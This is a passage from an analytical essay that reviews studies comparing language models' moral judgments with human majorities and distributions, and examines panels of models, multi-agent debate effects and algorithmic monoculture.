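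The models matched the average better than a single person would. The spread among raters suggests that a typical rater's scores would correlate with the average at roughly 0.87. This fits the idea that a model aggregates many people's judgments, although the crude program would also match the average better than a typical rater.

The second row is evidence that the models relied on familiar wording. After the changes, the average human rating switched between good and bad on eight of the 30 scenarios, but GPT-4o-mini's rating never switched. It rated setting traps for stray cats and for rats as unethical, while people condemned setting traps for cats and approved of setting them for rats. It also gave −3.9 to a person who "ran on the course during the marathon in order to win", probably because the original described a runner taking a shortcut.

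Some of the drop comes from the scenarios themselves. Several are absurd (one person rescues a tree from an injured kitten), and people disagreed about them much more than about the originals. Both people and models were told that the strange wording was deliberate, but so many human averages were close to zero that a lower correlation was almost inevitable. All four models are old or small by the standards of 2026, so the experiment is weak evidence of how today's leading models would do. It does show that a near-perfect correlation on familiar items doesn't guarantee a good one on new items.

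### Ranking, verdict and share

A model can match people's moral judgments in three ways. It can rank acts from worst to best as people do, give the verdict that most people give, or reproduce the share of people on each side, which is called distributional match. If 60% of people call an act wrong and a model calls it wrong in 95% of its runs, the model matches the majority verdict but misses the share by 35 points. The table shows this act and three others, all invented.

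| Act | People who call it wrong | Model runs that call it wrong | Same majority verdict? | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | yes | 10 |
| B | 60% | 95% | yes | 35 |
| C | 52% | 48% | no | 4 |
| D | 30% | 2% | yes | 28 |

The model ranks all four acts in the same order as people do, so rank correlation alone would show a perfect match. On act C, however, the model gets the share nearly right but the majority verdict wrong. A good distributional match therefore doesn't guarantee the correct majority verdict when opinion is almost evenly split.

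The second and third goals conflict when each user asks only once. If a model reproduced the human split on act B, four in ten users would get the minority verdict, and those answers would count as wrong on a test of majority agreement. A model that always gives the majority verdict passes that test, but its users don't learn from the answer that 40% of people disagree.

The Dillion study measured something close to the first kind of match, though its correlation used the size of the ratings as well as their order. The same version of GPT-3.5 did badly on the third kind. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with the model and could analyse only eight. In the other six, almost every run gave the same answer, even on questions about political orientation and moral philosophy. They named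 this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of opinion as if they had one right answer.

Newer models match majority moral judgment well. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared models with the majority of its human annotators on several kinds of ethical question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. The annotators' agreement among themselves was 88.1%, and the paper's other statistics imply that this is how often two annotators agreed with each other. A person usually agrees with a majority more often than with another individual. If two people agree 88.1% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a typical person agrees with the majority of a large group between 88% and 94% of the time, so the models are at the lower end of the human range. They did best on everyday moral questions and worse on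 questions of justice.

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of models matching the majority's moral verdict but not the share of people who held it. Ten leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the morally better person from pairs in which each person was described by two acts. Twenty-five human participants judged ten of these pairs. In five pairs, one person was clearly better, and 91% of the human choices went to the person the models ranked higher. The other five pairs compared someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong to someone with two minor virtues. All ten models ranked the first person higher every time. Most participants agreed on all five pairs, but with majorities of only 56% to 72%.

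The models matched the majority verdict on all ten pairs, but their rankings don't show that 38% of the human choices on the last five pairs went against the majority. With 25 participants, a 56% majority is 14 people against 11, so some of those majorities might vanish in a larger sample. The models' rankings also came from a tournament of many comparisons, so they don't show how often a model would choose each person if asked about the same pair repeatedly.

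### The Pluralistic Moral Gap

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of distributional match. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their lives and strangers say whether they behaved badly. The posts date from the second half of 2024, which the researchers say was after the GPT models' training cutoff. Because models' training data includes a great deal of this forum, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral dilemma, then asked it three times whether the result seemed to come from the forum. They kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) that it never attributed to the forum. These had 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 each.

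Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had, calling the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable and giving a reason. A model's gap on a dilemma was the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of its runs that chose "acceptable". OpenAI's o1 had the smallest average gap of the ten, at 23 points, followed by o3-mini at 24 and GPT-4o-mini at 25. The three Claude models averaged 29 to 33 points, and the other four models 31 to 34. Telling GPT models to answer as Reddit users of various ages and genders didn't help. A council that drew its answers from all the models had an average gap of 22 points, only one point smaller than o1's.

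Russo and colleagues sorted the dilemmas into five bands of nearly equal size, according to the share of people on the majority side. The models matched people well when at least 90% agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the gap between models and people rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the council. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgments only when consensus is high.

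To help interpret these numbers, the table shows how far two simple strategies would typically be from the human share. One answers by tossing a coin, and the other always gives the human majority's verdict.

| Share of people on the majority side | Coin toss | Always the majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 5 points | 45 points |
| 60–70% | 15 | 35 |
| 70–80% | 25 | 25 |
| 80–90% | 35 | 15 |
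| 90–100% | 45 | 5 |
| Average | 25 | 25 |

The gap would also grow with disagreement for a model that gave the majority verdict on every dilemma, because it would never express the minority view. The rising gap therefore shows that models' answers are too one-sided, not that they pick the wrong side of contested dilemmas. The researchers observed that on the most contested dilemmas even the best models often gave a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

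On average, a coin toss would do about as well as GPT-4o-mini and better than any of the Claude models. The models do well where people agree and badly where opinion is divided, the opposite of a coin toss. Neither is much use for telling users how divided people are.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues used a separate program to extract the values mentioned in each explanation and sorted them into 60 groups. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Part of this difference is expected, because thousands of people wrote the human explanations, while ten models, each with its own habits of phrasing, wrote the others.

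To close the gap, the researchers gave the models a different set of values to weigh on each run. They sampled these values in proportion to how often people mention them when discussing similar topics. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most contested dilemmas. More randomness alone could explain the drop on contested dilemmas but not the average drop, since random answers would match people poorly on dilemmas where people agree.

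The results are almost too good, because with 32 human judgments and 32 model answers per dilemma, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 8 points even if the underlying shares were identical. On the most contested dilemmas, chance would produce a gap of about 10 points, twice the reported figure. The value frequencies also came from explanations of the same dilemmas used to test the method. A replication with new dilemmas would show how much of the improvement is real.

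The human shares are also flawed. Commenters choose which posts to answer and can read earlier replies first, so their verdicts are not independent. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that the forum attracts people who are comfortable discussing personal matters online. They may also have selected unusual dilemmas by keeping only the posts that GPT-4o-mini didn't recognise.

### When the circumstances change

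A person might refuse to smuggle medicine for a stranger but do it for their own sick child. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether models that agree with people about a basic scenario also revise their judgments as people do when the details change. They started with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. Where possible, they added versions that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family.

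Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. The answers of 132 people surveyed on 20 of the scenarios moved in the same direction. People's answers moved most when family was involved (12.2 points) and least when the benefits were spelled out (8.3 points), whereas the benefits had the largest effect on most models.

For each model, the researchers counted the scenarios where it agreed with the human survey on the basic version. They treated shares between 40% and 60% as a third category, "ambiguous". They then correlated each model's shifts with people's shifts across the 20 scenarios. The table shows the model from each provider that matched people best.

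| Model | Agreement on basic scenarios | Benefits | Suffering | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that how often a model agrees with people on the basic scenarios is largely separate from whether its judgments shift as people's do. Their main example is OpenHermes, a small open model. It agreed with people on only seven of the 20 basic scenarios, about as many as it would by guessing among three categories, but had two of the highest correlations. Among the other models, the two that agreed with people most on the basic scenarios also had the highest average correlations, so the table only weakly supports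 the claim.

The human survey is too small to settle the question. Each participant saw one version of each scenario, so if the four versions were evenly distributed, about 33 people judged each version. With groups of that size, the difference between two shares has a standard error of about 12 points, as large as the average human shift. Because of this error, even a model that responded exactly as people do would show only a modest correlation with the measured human shifts. With 20 scenarios, a correlation below about 0.45 is not statistically significant, and only three of the 18 correlations in the table exceed that.

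Even so, the study gives good reason not to assume that a model that agreed with people about the original case will track their opinions as the circumstances change. Schröder's reworded scenarios give another reason, since models barely reacted to changes that mattered a great deal to people. Sauter and Schirmer also found that newer models from most providers followed rules more firmly in the basic scenarios than their predecessors did. If that trend continues, models may match the distribution of human opinion on contested questions less closely as they improve in other ways.

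### Agreement in the Moral Turing Test

A model's verdicts can be popular without matching the distribution of human verdicts. In *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5, each run 30 times, answered 60 scenarios and explained their choices. Some scenarios were trivial, some were impersonal dilemmas such as diverting a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, and some were personal ones such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. Another 230 people then read samples of the answers, guessed whether a human or a machine had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. (For a third of them, the researchers had disguised the machine's answers with typing errors and shorter sentences.)

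Without the disguise, participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time for the older version and 71% for the newer. They agreed more with human answers on trivial questions and more with the model's answers on personal dilemmas, though the latter preference was significant only for the newer version. They also tended to disagree with answers they believed a machine had written, whether or not one had.

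Readers' preference for the model on personal dilemmas may come from its consistency. Suppose 70% of people reject pushing the man and a model rejects it every time. A randomly chosen reader agrees with the model 70% of the time but with a random person only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Anyone who always gave the majority verdict would have the same advantage. The study's measure also counts agreement with the explanation, so consistency explains at most part of the preference.

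The researchers have changed their account of how well the models match people. Their 2024 preprint reported a misalignment because the models distinguished between personal and impersonal dilemmas and the human sample did not. *A moral Turing test*, the version published in August 2026, reports that both people and models make the distinction. The human result is the same in both versions (t = 2.8), but the preprint required p below 0.001 for significance, which the result missed, and the published paper uses the usual 5% level. The published reading is better, because missing such a strict threshold with 30 people is poor evidence that they make no distinction.

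The models still appear to exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of dilemma, which was 0.69 standard deviations for people, 2.23 for the older model and 12.11 for the newer one. The last number is so large partly because the newer model's answers hardly varied between runs, which makes the standard deviation tiny. This is another sign that the models' answers vary less than people's. The published paper also drops the preprint's claim that the models were much more willing than people to sacrifice one person to save several. They were no more willing, and the newer model was less willing in personal dilemmas.

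In a different study with a similar name, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults compared moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4. According to Schröder and colleagues, the participants found GPT-4's evaluations more rational and trustworthy. That is evidence about how persuasive GPT-4's writing was, but people can find an answer persuasive even if few of them would have given it.

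### Whose majority

Different groups of people can reach opposite majority verdicts. The best-known comparison across countries is the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars that can't avoid a fatal crash. Participants choose whom the car should spare, for example passengers or pedestrians, or the young or the old. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* gave models the same kind of choice.

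According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, larger models come close to the worldwide average of human preferences, but where people lean one way, the models choose that side almost every time. The review also reports that the match is good when questions are asked in some languages and poor in others.

The match can also change when a company updates a model. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared versions of GPT-3.5 released between March 2023 and January 2024. It measured how much a trait raises the chance of being spared, with 0 for no effect. The preference for sparing women fell from 0.5 in the first version to 0.2 in the last, closer to people's 0.1. The preference for humans over animals started at 0.7, close to people's level, and fell to 0.2. The later versions had almost no preference for sparing the young, compared with 0.5 for people, and favoured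 pedestrians far more strongly than people did (0.6 against 0.1). A close match found for one version may therefore not hold for a later version with the same name.

Asking a language model moral questions in another language is a poor substitute for asking people who speak it. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models in six languages and found that their verdicts changed with the language. But the values behind the verdicts corresponded only sparsely and inconsistently to those that surveys had measured in the communities that speak each language. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their overall consequences, was the most common kind in five of the six languages.

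*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* shows that whether a model matches the majority can depend on how the majority is defined. It uses an earlier survey of bilingual students in which 39.2% chose to do nothing about a runaway trolley, 34% chose to flip a switch and 26.9% chose to push a man. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose to flip the switch. Doing nothing was the most popular single option, but 61% of the students, like the models, chose to sacrifice one person by some means. The students more often chose to intervene in English and to do nothing in Persian.

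Pooling countries can hide such differences completely. Suppose 80% of people in one country call an act wrong and 20% do in another of the same size. A model that calls it wrong in half its runs matches the pooled share but is off by 30 percentage points in each country. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) therefore compares how much moral judgments vary between countries in surveys with how much they vary in models' answers. Large international surveys make such comparisons possible, and *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) uses two, the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's. High correlations across age groups and genders, like those Dillion and colleagues reported, can't replace this test. Nearly every group agrees that shaking a baby is wrong, so a model can match all of them on such items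 even if it can't predict where they differ.

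## Panels of models on moral questions

If nine models all call a lie wrong, their agreement supports that verdict only if the question has a correct answer. Joshua Cohen's *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy* (1986) set out this requirement for human voters. Voting can help find the correct decision if the standard of correctness depends neither on current consensus nor on the outcome of the vote, and if votes express beliefs about what meets that standard rather than personal preferences. Cohen added that voters should revise their beliefs partly based on how others vote, which is harder to reconcile with votes being independent of one another.

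### Three standards of correctness

Suppose a nurse tells a dying man that his son is on his way, though the son has refused to come. Her lie could be wrong in at least three senses.

A panel's verdict could be wrong as a matter of moral fact, whatever anyone thinks. If such facts exist, the jury theorem applies to them as it does to arithmetic. But nobody can check whether the voters are competent, because any answer key would record someone's moral views. Agreement among the voters doesn't establish their competence either. On two-way questions, two independent voters with accuracy p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% whether p is 0.9 or 0.1. A panel that is usually right can therefore show the same level of agreement as one that is usually wrong, so any method that infers accuracy from agreement has to assume that the voters are right more often than not. Researchers can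 test whether models contradict themselves or whether they condemn acts that everyone condemns, but passing such tests doesn't establish competence on disputed cases. A shared error under this standard would be a false moral belief that all the models picked up from the people who wrote their training text.

"Wrong" could also mean that most members of a stated population, such as adults in Kenya in 2026, would call the lie wrong. This standard doesn't meet Cohen's condition because it is current consensus. It does meet the weaker condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the vote must not determine what is correct, so the theorem applies and researchers can check the models' competence with a survey. Most existing tests use this kind of standard. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that evaluations focus mainly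 on whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios. Models would share an error if they made the same mistake about what the population thinks, for instance if they all gave the answer most Americans would give when most Kenyan adults would disagree.

Finally, the lie could be wrong in the sense that people would condemn it after reflecting under stated conditions, such as knowing the relevant facts, hearing the best case for each side and taking a week to think. The theorem applies if someone fixes these conditions in advance and most people who met them would reach the same verdict. If reflective people would split evenly, there is no correct yes-or-no answer, only a share to estimate. Researchers can roughly check competence by putting a random sample of people through the process and then polling them. A shared error would be a first reaction that the models repeat and that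 people would abandon on reflection.

An easier check is to examine how models reason. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes MOREBENCH, which does this instead of scoring outcomes, using 1,000 scenarios with 23,018 criteria written by experts. A model that raises the considerations experts think relevant does part of what reflection requires, but the test doesn't show what people would conclude.

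The three standards can give different results for the same vote. If 70% of people condemn the nurse's lie at first but only 40% would after reflection, a panel that condemns it is right under the second standard and wrong under the third. We don't know whether it is right under the first.

The panel's question should therefore make clear which standard applies. According to the Stanford entry, political votes are often ambiguous, since voters in a presidential election might be judging who best promotes the public good or who best satisfies citizens' preferences. "Was the nurse wrong?" is ambiguous in the same way. One model may predict what most people would say, while another may apply a rule against lying that its developer trained into it. Their votes would then answer different questions, and the majority might not be a reliable answer to either.

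### Agreement inherited from human text

Under the second standard, it is hardly a problem if models agree only because they learned from the same human text, though this is a common objection to model crowds. A model learns what people think from what they write, so if most people condemn a lie and every model condemns it too, the models have all learned the right answer. Their votes are correlated, but correlation doesn't make a panel less accurate when it is always right.

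Under the first standard, the same agreement may reflect a shared bias. Suppose developers had trained nine models only on books and newspapers printed in a slave-owning society. The models would probably agree that slavery was acceptable, and they would match most of the people who wrote those texts. If slavery is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, all nine would be wrong, and adding a tenth model trained on the same texts would make the verdict look more secure without correcting it.

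Inherited agreement also does not guarantee success under the second standard. The people who wrote the training text must resemble the population in question, and the surveys of single models showed that they often don't. Under the third standard, success depends largely on which parts of the text a model learns from. People write down arguments and changes of mind as well as first reactions, so a model could in principle learn their considered views. Tuning on the preferences of raters who judge answers quickly may make this less likely.

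Agreement among models would be better evidence of a moral fact if the models had learned from separate sources. If one had learned only from classical Chinese texts, another only from medieval Arabic ones and a third only from modern English ones, a verdict they shared would be harder to attribute to one society's prejudices, though all three societies could still share a prejudice. Panels of today's leading models lack even this separation, because their developers all draw on the same public web.

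### Same verdict, different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* measured how closely models agree with one another and with people. Its 500 items come from ETHICS, a collection of moral test questions, and each has two possible verdicts. Three human annotators, drawn from a pool of five, judged each item. The study's three leading models matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the items, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. The models agreed with one another on 91% of the items.

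The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of the effective number of votes, though the paper doesn't give one or combine the models' votes. Two models disagreed on 8.8% of the items. Because only two verdicts were possible, exactly one of the models matched the human majority on each of those items. We can use this to work out how often both departed from the majority. The table compares that rate with the rate expected from independent models of the same accuracy.

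| | The three models | Independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Two models agree | 91% | 80% |
| Two models both depart from the human majority | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| All three depart from it | 2.6% to 7.0% | 0.1% |
| The majority of the three matches the human majority | 84% to 93% | 96% |

The last two rows give ranges because the published averages don't show how the disagreements were distributed. The correlation between two models' departures is about 0.56, so the three models count as roughly 1.4 independent votes. This is similar to the result on non-moral tasks, where nine models counted as about two.

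Some of the shared departures may not be errors, because a majority of three people is an unreliable answer key. Suppose the annotators were a random sample of some population, and a model always gave that population's majority verdict. Given how often two annotators agreed, this perfect model would match the three-person majority on between 88.1% and 98.8% of the items. The lower figure applies if people split evenly on some items and are unanimous on the rest, and the higher one if the level of disagreement is the same on every item. The three models could therefore be close to perfect or about ten points short. An unrepresentative majority also counts against all the models at once, which inflates the correlation of 0.56.

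Harder dilemmas make the problem worse. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) had three people judge 100 everyday dilemmas and make two decisions about each. On one of those decisions, any two of them agreed only about 66% of the time. By the same reasoning, two separate panels of three people would reach the same majority verdict on only 66% to 79% of such dilemmas. A study that scores models on dilemmas like these needs far more than three people per item.

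*Agreement Is Not Alignment* also asked people and models to give their reasons when they judged an everyday act wrong, by picking one or more of ten principles such as avoiding harm, telling the truth or keeping promises. The paper measures the overlap between two annotators' lists by dividing the number of principles on both lists by the number on at least one. If one annotator picks harm and honesty and another picks harm and respect, the overlap is one third.

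| Average overlap or agreement | Among the three models | Among people | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday acts | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Principles, excuses for not doing a duty | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Why an excuse fails or succeeds | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

(The last column pools the three leading models with four smaller open ones.)

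On everyday acts, a model's reasons were almost as close to a person's (0.35) as another person's were (0.42), although the paper emphasizes the gap between people and models. The similarity among the models' own reasons (0.69) matters more for a panel. People who reach the same verdict often do so for different reasons. This is much less common among the three models, so polling all of them adds little variety of reasons.

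People and models also gave different kinds of reasons. In one item, the question "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" is answered with the excuse "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. For everyday acts, the models cited disrespect more often than people did, and broken promises and dishonesty less often.

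Such differences could lead to errors on new cases. Suppose someone breaks a promise very politely. A judge who objects to broken promises will condemn this, but one who objects to disrespect may not. If the models judge by the reasons they give, and those reasons are alike, they will tend to err on the same new cases, even if each matched the human majority on the old ones. But the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdicts, and the same is true of people's explanations. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* does not claim that they are. All five annotators also share a broadly Central European background, so people from other backgrounds might have given reasons closer to the models' or further from them.

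### Everyday dilemmas

Models disagree much more about the messy conflicts that people post on r/AmITheAsshole, the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues used. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models more than 10,000 of these posts. According to an automated summary of the paper, the models agreed little with one another, yet an ensemble of them approximated the human consensus. This suggests that individual quirks cancelled out, as one would hope from Condorcet's theorem. But an ensemble can approximate the consensus and still do no better than its best member, and several panels on non-moral tasks did no better than theirs.

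In a later paper, *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, the same researchers (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) chose the 1,000 posts on which commenters disagreed most, out of 3,272 from early 2025. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each gave a separate verdict on these posts, then debated them in pairs. The models could blame the narrator, the other side, both or neither, or ask for more information. The last column of the table shows how often two models would agree if each chose verdicts at random in the proportions it actually used.

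| Pair | Same verdict | Expected from the models' leanings alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66% | 47% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 54% | 45% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini agreed only nine percentage points more often than would be expected by chance, given how often each model gives each verdict. GPT-4.1 cleared the narrator and blamed the other side in about 80% of cases, while Gemini did so in about half and blamed the narrator alone in a third. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found even wider differences on posts from the same forum. GPT-4.1 assigned a probability of 87% to the verdict that clears the narrator, while Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, assigned it 23%.

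Some of this disagreement comes from unstable models, not from different moral outlooks. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked each model for verdicts without mentioning a debate, Gemini's matched its first-round debate verdicts only about 54% of the time, so changing the instructions altered its answers about as much as switching models would have. In the distractor study, adding emotionally neutral, morally irrelevant text raised the probability that Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, cleared the narrator from 47% to 73%. Errors like these lower the correlation between models, and a large enough panel could average some of them out. But they also make each model less accurate, so a low correlation by itself is not a good sign.

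Strong leanings can undermine a model's competence. Because there are five possible verdicts, the theorem that applies is List and Goodin's for plurality votes, and its competence condition must hold whichever verdict is correct. If most people blamed the narrator alone in a quarter of the dilemmas, GPT-4.1, which gave that verdict in at most about 6% of cases, could be right on no more than a quarter of those dilemmas. In them, it would very probably clear the narrator more often than blame them. A panel of models with the same leaning would get most of those dilemmas wrong, and a larger panel would do so more reliably.

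### Human majorities and human disagreement

Russo and colleagues assembled a council of ten models, which is the clearest case of a moral ensemble scored against people. They compared its answers with the shares of people holding each opinion, not with majority verdicts. The council was only one percentage point closer to the human shares than its best member. But its members were off by 29 or 30 points on average, so the council improved on its typical member by seven or eight points.

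A council's share is roughly the average of its members' shares, so its gap can be smaller than their average gap only if some members' shares are above the human share and others are below it. If 60% of people accept an act and two models accept it in 100% and 30% of their runs, the models miss by 40 and 30 points, but their average of 65% misses by only five. The council did improve on its members' average gap, so the ten models did not all err in the same direction on every dilemma. But someone with survey data to identify the best model would have gained almost nothing by adding the other nine.

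Neither Russo and colleagues nor Sachdeva and van Nuenen report an effective number of votes for moral questions, so no direct measurement confirms the estimate of 1.4 for three models. The number may well be higher on contested Reddit posts, because the models agreed less there. Calculating it would require the commenters' verdicts as an answer key, but the debate study used them to select the posts, not to score the models.

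A panel might still be useful, even if nobody trusted its majority, if its disagreements showed which questions people disagree about. None of these studies tests this directly. Models disagreed on 9% of the items from ETHICS, where people mostly agreed, and on 34% to 47% of the contested Reddit posts, which fits the idea. But the two studies used different models and different numbers of possible verdicts, and five options leave much more room for disagreement than two.

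Models' verdicts do not always reflect how divided people are. On the dilemmas that divided people most, even the best models that Russo and colleagues tested often gave only one verdict. The ten models in Zhang's study were unanimous on pairs where the human majority was as small as 56%. A unanimous panel is therefore weak evidence that people agree, though a split panel may be better evidence that they are divided. A split could also occur because one model misread the story or reacted to an irrelevant detail.

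A proper test would need dilemmas on which people range from near-unanimous to evenly split, with at least a hundred human judgments on each. Researchers could set some of these dilemmas aside and check whether the split among models predicts the split among people on them. They should also ask a single model what share of people would condemn the act. If its estimates were as accurate as the panel's, there would be little reason to poll the other models.

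### Discussion before the vote

Cohen wanted voters to learn from one another, and a panel of models can do this by discussing a case before voting. The Stanford entry describes discussion as a way for voters to share sources. Sharing makes voters more alike because they rely on the same evidence and arguments, but it also gives each voter more of both. According to the entry, discussion should improve judgment in most cases, although groups sometimes spread misleading evidence or follow a bad leader, and those whose members already think alike have little to gain.

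In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, one model often acted as the leader. When two models disagreed, each read the other's verdict and explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. In 1,000 debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its original verdict in six and Gemini in 412. The two reached agreement after the first round in 290 debates, so at least 284 of these must have ended on GPT-4.1's original verdict. This is close to the opinion-leader model of dependence, in which a panel is hardly more reliable than its leader. GPT-4.1 led because it changed its verdict less often, and nothing in the study suggests that its verdicts were better.

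When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 tended to adopt the verdict it had just read. If Claude went first, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66% when they answered separately. If GPT-4.1 went first, they agreed only about 40% of the time, so Claude seems to have disagreed more often after reading GPT-4.1's answer than when it answered separately.

When all three models took turns, nearly every debate ended in agreement, but the verdict depended on the order in which they went. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, the panel cleared the narrator in over 70% of the dilemmas, and this effect disappeared when Claude went second. Under any of the three standards, whether the narrator was at fault can't depend on the order of the models. So whenever changing the order changed the verdict, at least one order produced a wrong answer, even if all three models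 agreed on it.

Instructing the models to value consensus as much as correctness reduced failures to agree from 17% to 7% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, and from 9% to 6% for GPT-4.1 and Claude. According to the paper's text, consensus did not rise, but its figures support this only for the pair of Claude and Gemini. All three models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may be less easily swayed.

Discussion can also move a whole group in one direction. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six models on dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to produce a better overall outcome. In the solo condition, a model wrote an argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the case for six rounds, with instructions to seek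 consensus, and then each rated the act privately.

Groups rated the rule-breaking as more acceptable than solo models did. The effect came from personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others. Ratings did not change significantly for impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch. For personal dilemmas, the estimated shift was 0.59 on a log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of a rating above any given level by about 1.8. If a solo model rated an act 5 or higher 30% of the time, a group member would do so about 44% of the time. The shift was largest for Gemma 3, where the 30% would become 69%. For GPT-4.1, the shift was significant only in groups of three.

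Averaging separate solo ratings could not have produced this shift, because the average has the same expected value as a single rating. Pooled knowledge can't explain it either, since identical copies know the same things. One possible cause is that the copies kept encouraging each other. In the paper's sample discussion, an enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on both of a parent's children unless the parent hands over one. Over twelve turns, the two copies' ratings of handing over a child rise from 2 to 6 without ever falling, and one copy then gives a 7 in private. They praise each other's insight throughout, and neither argues for returning to a lower rating. A single example proves little, but if this pattern is typical, the two final ratings are closer to one independent judgment than to two.

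The experiment also can't separate the effect of being in a group from the effect of a longer text. A group member rates the act after reading many pages of argument, whereas a solo model writes only one page. Having a single copy reconsider its own answer over the same number of turns would show whether its ratings drift upwards without a group. Assigning one copy in the group to argue against the act would show whether the drift depends on every member arguing the same way. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest assigning starting positions and adding dissenting voices.

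Keshmirian and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which human groups shifted in the same direction, but they collected no new human judgments for comparison. One of these studies attributes the human shift entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues say that the models' shift has other causes, such as greater impartiality or less regard for rules, but their evidence is confusing. They acknowledge that their pooled result on one questionnaire resembles the human pattern. On another, they write that groups became more impartial, but in their table of differences between group and solo ratings, the figure for impartiality is negative for five of the six models and the figure for accepting harm as a means is positive for five of the six. If positive numbers mean higher ratings in groups, impartiality fell in most models. If they mean lower ratings, acceptance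 of harm fell in most models, which fits poorly with the main finding.

Whether the shift improves the panel's verdicts depends on the standard. Under the second standard, it would improve the verdicts of models that are more reluctant than the population to break rules and worsen those of models that are already more willing. The study doesn't show which models fall into each group, because it compares the direction of the human and model shifts but not their ratings of the same acts. Under the third standard, six rounds of argument may fall short of reflection, because reflection should include hearing the other side, and two copies that agree from the start may never present it. Someone who wants both independent votes and the benefits of discussion can record each model's verdict before and after the discussion, then compare both sets of verdicts with the judgments of people who have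 heard both sides.

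## When many decision-makers rely on similar models

Shared errors can do harm even when nobody combines the models' answers. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan to a creditworthy borrower, she can try another bank. But if every bank scores applications with the same model, or with models that make the same mistakes, the next bank will probably refuse her too. This is called model monoculture. Many decisions depend on one model, or on different models that behave alike, so the same mistakes recur across them.

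### Two firms and a shared ranking

The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region planted with a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argued that sharing a model can lower the quality of decisions even in ordinary conditions, without any shock comparable to a crop disease. This can happen even if the shared model is more accurate than anything the decision-makers could produce alone.

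In the main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can make its own ranking or use a more accurate one from an outside vendor. The errors in the firms' own rankings are independent, but the vendor gives both firms the same ranking.

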